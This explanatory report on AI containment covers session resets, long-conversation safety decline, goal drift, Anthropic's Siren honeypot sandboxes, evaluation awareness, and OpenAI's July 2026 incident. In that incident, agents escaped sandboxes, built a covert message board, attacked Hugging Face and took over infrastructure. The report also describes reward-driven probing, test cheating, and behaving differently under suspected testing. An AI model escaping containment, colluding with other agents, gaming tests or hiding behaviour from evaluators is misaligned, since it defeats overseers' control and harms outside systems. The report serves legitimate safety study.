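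Under MONA, an agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer does not see why it is good. MONA also does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers instead of solving the problem. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable but gives it more opportunities to cheat. MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, so a model may still pursue a long plan for other reasons, such as a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

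In January 2025, Farquhar and his co-authors advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring seemed enough. They expected that advice to change as systems became more capable.

The method would be more practical if software could learn to act as the overseer. Heath tried this on the camera task by replacing the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may mean only that the classifiers were too weak for the agent to learn anything from them. Training was also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one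 run. Longer training might lead the agent to do the task properly or to block the camera.

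## Do shorter sessions make AI systems behave better?

If a model behaves worse late in a session than at the start, a developer could improve its behaviour just by ending sessions sooner. Microsoft tried this publicly in 2023.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that within about a week, news outlets were describing replies that read as angry, fearful or confused. In one exchange with the Washington Post, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents, recounts a conversation in which the chatbot said it loved a New York Times reporter and insisted that the reporter's marriage was loveless.

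Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the preview's first week, reported that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two explanations. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to match the tone of the user's messages, so a user who pressed it hard enough could draw out a style Microsoft had not intended. In a second post under the same title, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context.

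Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit therefore mainly affected people who used the chatbot for entertainment or long discussions rather than to search for something, and many users soon asked for longer chats. In a follow-up post, Microsoft described the limit as a response to "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing would not typically find.

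Microsoft then loosened the limit. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported an increase to six turns per session and 60 per day within about a week. By 1 June 2023, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, users had 30 turns per session and 300 per day. That is twice the length at which Microsoft had first found problems, so by then the company was either relying on other fixes or accepting some remaining risk. None of its posts compares the chatbot's replies before and after the limit, so the episode shows why a company might shorten sessions but not how well it works.

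### Safety over a long conversation

OpenAI described a similar weakness in ChatGPT two years later, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

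*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured the effect in three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. The researchers used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. In the short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch to the assistant's sixth reply. In the long ones, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request to the fifty-first reply.

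| Assistant's reply | Safe replies, lowest to highest of six model–request pairs | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85–100% | 96% |
| Sixth | 38–61% | 49% |
| Fifty-first | 15–44% | 31% |

The decline began around the second reply, and by the sixth the average had lost 47 of the 65 points it would eventually lose. A limit like Bing Chat's would have ended these conversations after much of the decline had occurred. To prevent most of it, a developer would have to reset after one or two replies, which would leave very little conversation.

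A determined user can also try again after each reset. For one request, Gemma's first reply was safe 85% of the time. If the replies are independent, a user who makes that request in ten new conversations has about an 80% chance of getting at least one unsafe first reply (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

The study does not show that length causes the decline, because the simulated user was hostile throughout and the study had no equally long harmless conversations for comparison. Salmani and Lewis did find that the user's messages tended to become safer over time while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. They suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions stay in the context and make further concessions more likely. They caution that a message can look harmless to the classifier and still pursue the original request.

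If earlier concessions cause the unsafe behavior, a reset should help because it deletes them. But resetting after a fixed number of turns would be crude, since it would also interrupt long, harmless conversations. The harness could instead end the session as soon as a classifier flags an unsafe reply.

Training can also reduce the decline in long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations that the company chose because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI wrote and scored this test itself, and nobody has run its models and the three open ones on the same conversations. Still, the high score suggests that the steep decline in the open models is not inevitable.

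### Drift from instructions and goals

A model can also lose track of legitimate instructions. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) tested models on problems whose conditions accumulate from turn to turn, as when someone planning a dinner keeps adding seating rules. With one of the study's four methods, accuracy fell from 72% at the first turn to 6% at the tenth for Qwen3-8B, and from 93% to 40% for the larger gpt-oss-120b.

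These figures are weaker evidence against long sessions than they appear, because the problem gets harder at every turn. Suppose each turn adds one condition, and a model satisfies each condition independently with its first-turn accuracy. By the tenth turn, gpt-oss-120b would satisfy all ten conditions 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 0.72¹⁰ ≈ 4%. Both are fairly close to the measured results, so the growing list of conditions could explain most of the decline. A reset would not shorten that list, because the model would still need all ten conditions to answer correctly in the new session.

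Studies of goal drift test whether an agent abandons a fixed goal. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of this kind, followed agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. All of the agents drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period under pressure from competing goals. Deeper into the context, the agents became more inclined to continue whatever pattern their history contained, and this pattern-matching appeared to cause part of the drift.

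Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a simulated investment fund and has instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead. No stock serves both goals. The researchers measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / T

where G is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total budget. Drift is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if all of it works against the goal. A fund with three quarters of its money in the right stocks and the rest in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.25.

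Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, while every newer model showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o-mini's example and generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The newer models had completed 30 steps on their own without this problem, so the harm came from what the history contained.

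Session length did matter when the history already contained bad behaviour. In another test, the agent had instructions to minimise emissions for a while and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten steps beyond it before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently brought drift back to zero within ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models often put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the ones already held. Clearing the context would remove GPT-4o-mini's example but leave the unwanted stocks in the account.

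The best evidence for resets came from a test in which each model continued from its own history. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and so did Claude when it could reason before acting. A fresh session would have started with the new instructions and no record of pursuing profit. This evidence therefore supports resetting when the task changes more than it supports resetting on a timer.

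Menon and colleagues ran each of these setups with only ten random seeds, and the handover test used a single drifted history. Their results varied considerably between runs, and experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

### Long runs and impossible tasks

The evidence most relevant to containment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during cybersecurity tests. The company had run the agents at several levels of reasoning effort, some of which allowed far more tokens than its products do. OpenAI investigated the incident in a technical report the following month and found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared software service.

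The tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Length and difficulty are hard to separate because an agent stops working once it solves its task, so long runs tend to be on tasks the agent cannot solve. OpenAI set the effort levels itself, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of length than comparing long runs with short ones would. But extra time may matter only when the intended way of solving the task is blocked, since an agent with a large allowance will finish an easy task early.

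No one knows how many of the 198 tasks are impossible, either. The test's creators warned that some might be, but others may just be too hard for the models tried so far. To separate the explanations, researchers could run tasks known to be solvable and tasks known to be impossible at several time limits. If long runs lead to probing only on the impossible tasks, then the blocked task causes the probing, and extra time mostly gives the model more opportunity to do it.

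OpenAI found that models had learned during training to probe their surroundings, especially when expected tools were missing or broken. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but its interface offered no way to set the time. It searched its environment, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. Training rewarded the result. Such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity. An obstacle may be enough to make a model with that history start probing, even in a short session, although a longer session gives it more chances to find a weakness.

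If a session were reset partway through an impossible task, a fresh agent would start the same task. Resets would limit how long each agent could search, but not how many agents searched, and agents passed discoveries from one run to another through the message board. OpenAI's results do not show whether ten one-hour runs would produce less probing than one ten-hour run. Removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report that it is stuck and stop, would address the obstacle directly.

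### What a reset costs

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how losing earlier work affects an agent's performance. The researchers gave five agents series of related machine learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while the other started every problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The researchers compared the two copies on 32 problems, leaving out the first in each series because neither copy had any experience to draw on.

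They scored the final solution and also how quickly good solutions appeared. The second score is

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

where B is the time allowed and best(t) is the highest score reached by time t. It is the average, over the whole period, of the best result so far. An agent that reaches 80 points after 6 of its 30 minutes and never improves gets 0.8 × 80 = 64. One that needs 15 minutes to reach the same 80 gets 40.

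| Agent | Final score with resets | Change in final score from keeping state | Change in U from keeping state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Every agent was faster when it kept its state, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents scored 24 points higher on average when they kept their state than when they were reset. By the deadline, the gap was 1.2 points. Much of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. A developer with time to spare might therefore lose little by resetting these agents, but one who pays by the minute would notice the slowdown.

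Keeping state sometimes hurt performance. Opus 5's final solution beat its reset copy's on only about a third of the problems. Some agents applied an earlier lesson where it did not fit, and Sonnet 4.6 stuck with a weaker type of forecasting model because of very specific notes. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and no series had more than five problems. An assistant with months of experience in one office would lose more from a reset.

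A full reset would also lose corrections. If the mail agent's owner explains that the accountant's messages are not junk, the reset erases the explanation along with the error, and the agent may make the same mistake the next day. The owner can put the correction in the agent's standing instructions, but then somebody has to decide which corrections belong there.

In conversations about suicide or violence, the lost information may be a warning sign. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request can look ordinary in one chat but alarming in light of an earlier one. OpenAI therefore had a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes that are available in later chats for a limited time when there is a serious concern. The company reports that, in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant spanning several conversations, safe responses improved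 by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many more responses were safe.

The same update improved safe responses within long single conversations, by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in harm-to-others cases. The earlier messages made the model safer because OpenAI had trained it to use them as evidence about the current request. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some errors may carry over into later chats.

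### A fresh context with an old workspace

Resets can also make an agent more active. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours, with no assigned task. After a few hours in one session, the agents did less and often fell into idle loops, even though software summarised old messages to free space in the context window. Restarting the session every hour helped. This was a practical remark about the setup, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it gives developers a reason other than containment to use resets.

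The agents kept their workspace between sessions, and five minutes before each restart they received a message to update their notes. One agent used its notes to continue a project through 25 consecutive sessions. Every hour, its context was cleared and the island was reset. The agent then read its list of the figures it had already laid out in blocks, chose one that wasn't on the list, and built it. The project was harmless, but an agent could continue a harmful one in the same way.

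In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the source code that defined their world, and others came across parallel runs and began interacting with them. Cloos and colleagues stopped this with a sandbox that hid the other files and blocked all network access except to the island. Hourly restarts could not have prevented this, because each new session would have had access to the same files.

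## How is containment tested?

Cloos and colleagues learned that their agents could read the source code of the simulated island because some agents read it. Most developers would rather find such a weakness before they depend on a sandbox. They can examine the boundary for holes, test whether a system is able to get through one, or give the system ordinary work and see whether it leaves when leaving would help. An agent escapes only if there is a hole, it is able to use the hole, and it does so, which makes the chance of an escape a product:

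P(escape) = P(hole) × P(able, given a hole) × P(leaves, given that it is able)

Most tests measure only one of these factors. If the mail agent stays in its sandbox only because it doesn't try to leave, the protection may disappear when the developer switches models.

### Holes, ability and inclination

Testers look for holes in a sandbox by reviewing its configuration and trying to access things it should block. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors do this for the agents that AI companies use internally. The assessors could check whether an agent can obtain credentials, computing power or data that its task does not require, and whether staff follow the company's own policies on restricting agents. They could also examine agents that run without a sandbox and decide whether the agents' access calls for stronger containment.

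Such a review can reveal holes but cannot prove that there are none, because testers find only the kinds they look for. Planting holes, as Takashita did in the trading application, measures how well the search works, although accidental holes may be harder to find. A result also applies only to the configuration tested. In some of its security tests, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a claim of containment state the configuration, tools, privileges, egress rules and threats it covers, along with a measured or justified limit on the chance of escape.

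Tests of ability measure whether a system can escape if it tries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a benchmark for this, and both AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* and the accompanying paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), treat escape by current agents as a real risk. An escape shows that the system tested can get out of that sandbox, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the system might have succeeded with more time, better tools or better instructions, and its successor might succeed without them.

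Inclination is harder to measure because it depends on the circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it propensity and points out that a measurement can become outdated as conditions change. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can simulate them all accurately, which isn't possible when its agents deal with unknown outsiders. The less it knows about operating conditions, the more it must rely on tests of ability. Anyone can write to the mail agent, so its developer should assume that if the agent is able to leave its sandbox, some message may eventually prompt it to.

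### Siren: sandboxes with deliberate flaws

Anthropic's Siren, published in November 2026, tests whether Claude models are inclined to escape a sandbox. It gives them routine tasks in intentionally weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before release.

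*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes the 26 sandboxes in Siren, Anthropic's honeypot system. They include Docker and gVisor containers, virtual machines, and Linux namespaces, which hide parts of a computer from a program. Each sandbox has a weakness that lets an agent escape, and outside it the agent can find a file, a credential, or a service that imitates the internet. A second, hardened sandbox with no connection to the outside world surrounds the weak one, so an agent that escapes the first can't reach any real systems.

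The tasks are ordinary software development and operations work. The instructions never permit the agent to leave its contained environment, but they may add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* notes that some tasks are impossible to finish from inside. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it adds to its products.

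Suppose an agent has to repair a backup job but lacks the password for the storage server. Opening a folder outside the sandbox, or trying to, counts as reaching outside. Logging in with a password it finds there counts as using what it found. If no reasonable reading of the task allowed the agent to use the password, the login also counts as misaligned use.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the four most recent models reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6–1.6%. These models were Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

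Faisal reports figures from a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, which counted any use of outside material, with or without reasonable grounds. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The two evaluations used different scenarios, so subtracting one rate from the other would not show how often a model had reasonable grounds.

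If every misaligned use began with the agent reaching outside the sandbox, at most about 1 in 13 of the times a recent model reached outside led to misaligned use (1.6 / 21 ≈ 7.6%). Punto Informatico mistakenly reports the misaligned-use rate, 0.6–1.6%, as the rate at which the newer models leave the sandbox, understating that rate by a factor of more than ten.

The fall in misaligned use is good evidence that the newer models show more restraint once they are outside the sandbox. But for a sandbox designer, whether a model reaches outside at all matters more, because the sandbox is there in case the model's restraint fails. An agent that has read a file outside has already crossed the boundary, and its context window now contains what it read, including any instructions planted in the file.

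Small differences between the recent models mean little. If each model ran each scenario once, a rate of 0.6% is about ten cases. The rates also depend on someone's judgment of what counted as a reasonable reading of each task.

Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better. O'Rahilly told WIRED that the company had added training meant to make models less likely to break rules during agentic tasks, and that this could be a driving factor (WIRED report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving*, 2026). If the training examples resemble Siren's scenarios, the models may have improved more on Siren than elsewhere.

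Anthropic also stresses that these rates do not show how often agents escape in real use. Every sandbox in Siren has a way out and something useful outside it. In a real deployment, most sandboxes should have no easy way out, and most tasks should give an agent no reason to look for one.

### Which measures kept agents inside

Anthropic used the same scenarios to test ways of keeping agents in a flawed sandbox. The simplest was a passage in the agent's instructions that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules. One rule was to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". Another measure was a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which gave the agent an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. The researchers also varied the wording of the tasks.

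| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| State the type of sandbox and its rules | 68–96% less often |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses | 7–33 percentage points lower |
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | At most 6 points of difference |
| Remove broad authority or orders to search thoroughly | 23–26 points lower in five of six models |

The first row gives relative reductions, and the other rows give reductions in percentage points. If a model reaches outside in 30% of scenarios, a 96% relative reduction lowers that rate to 1.2%, while a 7-point reduction lowers it to 23%.

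杨 reports that, with the rules in place, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. A model that started at 21% and improved by only 68% would still have reached outside in about 7% of scenarios, so the 68% improvement, which was the smallest, must have come from one of the older models.

In Siren, the phrases that made a difference were ones people include to get better work, which is awkward for developers. Some gave the agent wide powers over its machine, and others asked it to search thoroughly and report what it had covered. A mailbox owner who writes "look everywhere for the missing invoice" probably wants a thorough search and isn't thinking about the sandbox. Deadlines made little difference, although they look more dangerous.

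The reporting tool may help most with tasks an agent cannot finish, such as the unsolved tasks that dominated the agents' message board in OpenAI's July tests. The developer also learns about the flaw if somebody reads the reports.

The remaining measure was auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched off-limits material in 96–100% of cases of misaligned use. Anthropic got this result by replaying recorded runs, so an agent could not try another route after a refusal. Anthropic had also used Siren to tune auto mode, and a checker usually does better on the kind of case it was tuned on. In Anthropic's earlier figures for Claude Code, the automatic checker missed about 17% of actions that overstepped the agent's task.

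With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode combined, models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Zero cases in 1,700 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.2%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The uncertainty is somewhat greater here because Siren's scenarios share 26 sandboxes and are not fully independent.

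According to Faisal, these results show that clearly stated rules contain agents better than any wall. Siren cannot support that comparison, because Anthropic had weakened every wall in it. The company also warns that the measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws. Stating the rules works only if the agent is inclined to follow them. Siren tests whether agents leave when tempted, not when an attacker instructs them to, and an agent that obeys an attacker may also ignore the rules. Adding the passage takes almost no effort, so developers still have good reason to include it, but it does not justify weakening the sandbox.

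### When a model suspects a test

These rates are useful only if a model behaves roughly the same in tests as in real use. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, appears to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's automated audits of its models' behaviour. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript for signs that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice. Scores met Anthropic's threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

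cheema's objection is that Anthropic does not report how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test. Let r_s be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects one and r_n its rate when it does not. The rate that researchers measure is

r = q · r_s + (1 − q) · r_n

Models should suspect a test less often in real use, so the misbehavior rate without suspicion, r_n, is the better guide. If a model never misbehaves when suspicious, r_n = r / (1 − q), where r is the measured rate and q is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. A measured rate of 1% would then correspond to an r_n of about 1.8% if q were 43%, and 10% if q were 90%. But if suspicion makes the model behave worse, the measured rate is too high. Researchers who know q but not r_s, the misbehavior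 rate with suspicion, can't tell which way to correct the result.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a situation is real. OpenAI found something similar in its own models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

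peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the opposite for Claude Fable 5.2, a close relative of Mythos 5.2. In one tempting scenario, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The shortcut was also a form of cheating on a task, not an escape from a sandbox.

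These findings may not conflict. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents only that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their performance, but telling them what it measured improved performance substantially if the stated objective was correct and reduced it substantially if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective. An agent that mistakes a test of restraint for a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work. peralice's line mentioned agent behaviour, so it also gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint about the objective.

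Siren's most effective instruction lists the rules of the sandbox, which a suspicious model could also use to guess what is being tested. Some of the 68–96% improvement could come from the model recognising the test's objective rather than from the rules themselves. If so, the instruction would help less in a real deployment. Researchers could check this by comparing how much the rules help in runs where the model shows signs of suspicion and in runs where it does not.

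Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, and they can measure whether a model recognizes them as tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI measure this alongside whether models sabotage safety research. But hiding a test is difficult when the agent can examine its surroundings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's own platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

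OpenAI has begun to directly track the difference between tests and real use. This should work well for common decisions, such as how an agent responds to a warning. It will be harder for sandbox escapes, because developers hope to have few real cases to compare with the tests.

### Testing a reset

Testers of all kinds rely on resets to keep earlier runs from affecting later results. If an agent could read a note about a password left by an agent in an earlier run, its result would partly reflect that run.

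The comparisons in *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) depend on keeping runs separate. The benchmark tests 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey or matching invoices to purchase orders. Each model attempts every task once with correct information and once with outdated information that the software later corrects. Twelve tasks require the model to change something, such as a booking, and the model attempts these twice more. In both extra runs, the first request for the change gets an ambiguous reply, but the change has taken effect in only one of them. This makes 72 runs per model, or 1,080 in total.

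Each of these runs needs a fresh session and a fresh workspace. Otherwise, an agent might already know the correction or find a booking left over from an earlier run. In AGIBenchmark, the agent works in an isolated environment with fictional people and organisations, and it can act only through the tools for its task. Its bookings and payments don't affect any outside service, so nothing outside the environment needs to be undone. The scoring software runs separately from the agent and reads the final state of the environment and a log of events. Zhu and colleagues also used a second, separately written scoring program to check every result for task completion.

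The agents' own accounts of whether their workspaces were clean would have been a poor substitute, because the agents often didn't find out whether they had made a booking. In 235 of the 310 runs in which an agent received the ambiguous reply, it neither successfully checked the relevant state nor made a successful second attempt.

*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, runs each task in a temporary container and resets the environment after each evaluation. In tasks with several stages, files and memory last until the task ends, so researchers can study an attack that takes effect only after a delay without letting it affect the next task. AgentCanary also monitors the system, so testers can see what changed without relying on the agent's reply.

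Resets can fail during setup, before the agent acts. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) describes a measurement system that can reset sessions before reusing them. Under its strictest setting, the system stops the whole run if it cannot set up the isolation. It controls files and memory separately, so researchers can wipe one and keep the other. When researchers let attempts share a memory, the system runs them one at a time and does not automatically retry those that fail. A retry would inherit any changes the failed attempt had made to the memory.

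A leak between runs does not always improve an agent's scores. Zhou and colleagues let the model Qwen3.5-27B keep memories from earlier attempts at competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with one harness and fell with two others, whether the model kept memories for one problem, kept them across a series of problems, or used memories from the previous year's competition. Testers therefore cannot rely on suspiciously high scores to detect leaks. Uncontrolled reuse of memories can also make results depend on the order of the tasks, so testers can run the same tasks in several different orders. If an agent does consistently better or worse on a task when it follows a particular other task, information has probably passed between them.

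A developer can test a reset more directly with harmless markers. Software writes a different random string to each place where the agent can leave state, such as its working files, its memory store and the caches. After the reset, software outside the agent searches for the strings, and a fresh session tries to retrieve them through its ordinary tools. Leaving one channel open on purpose lets the developer check that the test can detect a leak. If 300 independent resets leave no marker behind, the failure rate for the places searched is probably below about 1%. The markers cannot reveal a leak through a place the developer forgot to list, so the agent's logs are worth checking for writes to unexpected places.

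## Under what conditions has containment failed?

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Wiping the sandboxes would have left the messages in place. Other boundaries failed because an approved connection did more than its designers realised, because software outside the sandbox trusted the agent's files, or because nobody had closed the boundary.

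### Isolated runs that shared a service

The service was a package store, which holds ready-made software for other programs to download. OpenAI hosted it so that agents could install what they needed without contacting the public internet. According to OpenAI, each run had its own container, but many runs shared a credential that let them write to the store.

In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board without exploiting any software flaw. Agents later exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet and gain administrator powers over the store. In early July, their activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board, according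 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board and found another way onto the internet.

The independent evaluator METR wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how their test was scored. The agents broke into some of Hugging Face's production systems, and agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much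 of the reading.

Sharing a service made it easier for every agent to get out. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain weakness. If they work alone, about one would find it, and only that agent could use it. If they share a message board, there is about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) that at least one finds it, and then all of them can use it.

Agents also spread errors and instructions through the board. Many already had the answers to their tasks but believed that the scoring software would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. One agent did not run code on Hugging Face's systems at first because nobody had authorised it. It ran the code after another agent posted an approval that the other agent had no authority to give. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

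### Why resetting each run could not have prevented it

The messages were in the store, so resetting a container did not delete them, and later runs could still use what earlier ones had discovered. Many runs also overlapped, so agents could read one another's messages before any reset was due. METR describes an agent that passed its unfinished research to another agent with the same task, which had joined the board about ten hours after it began.

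Rebuilding the store reset the right component and removed the messages, but neither a new store nor a new container can undo a model's training. OpenAI reports that the agents that found the new channel on 8 July ran on a model trained while the earlier channel was open. In its review, OpenAI also found rare cases in which training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate.

OpenAI thinks this training probably made the message board a more obvious idea, but it has not reported a comparison with a similar model that never had such a channel. METR found that the agents also had a clue in the store, where they could see traces of other agents' downloads, and that the permissions needed to install software were enough to post messages. A model with no history of improvised communication might also have found the channel, but later.

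Giving each run its own copy of the store, and deleting that copy when the run ended, would have closed this channel. A single read-only store might have closed it with fewer resources, as long as download requests left no traces that other runs could see.

### What OpenAI changed

After discovering the attack in July, OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test and removed the package store from the research containers. It required the containers' workloads to run in small virtual machines, at first with no outbound connections. It also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and stopped training models derived from it, which dealt with the part of the problem that the earlier rebuild had not fixed.

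OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, during which the company tested and strengthened its research environments. It has since removed other shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent access. High-risk code now runs behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. If agents take over a supporting service again, the outer barrier should still block their route to the internet.

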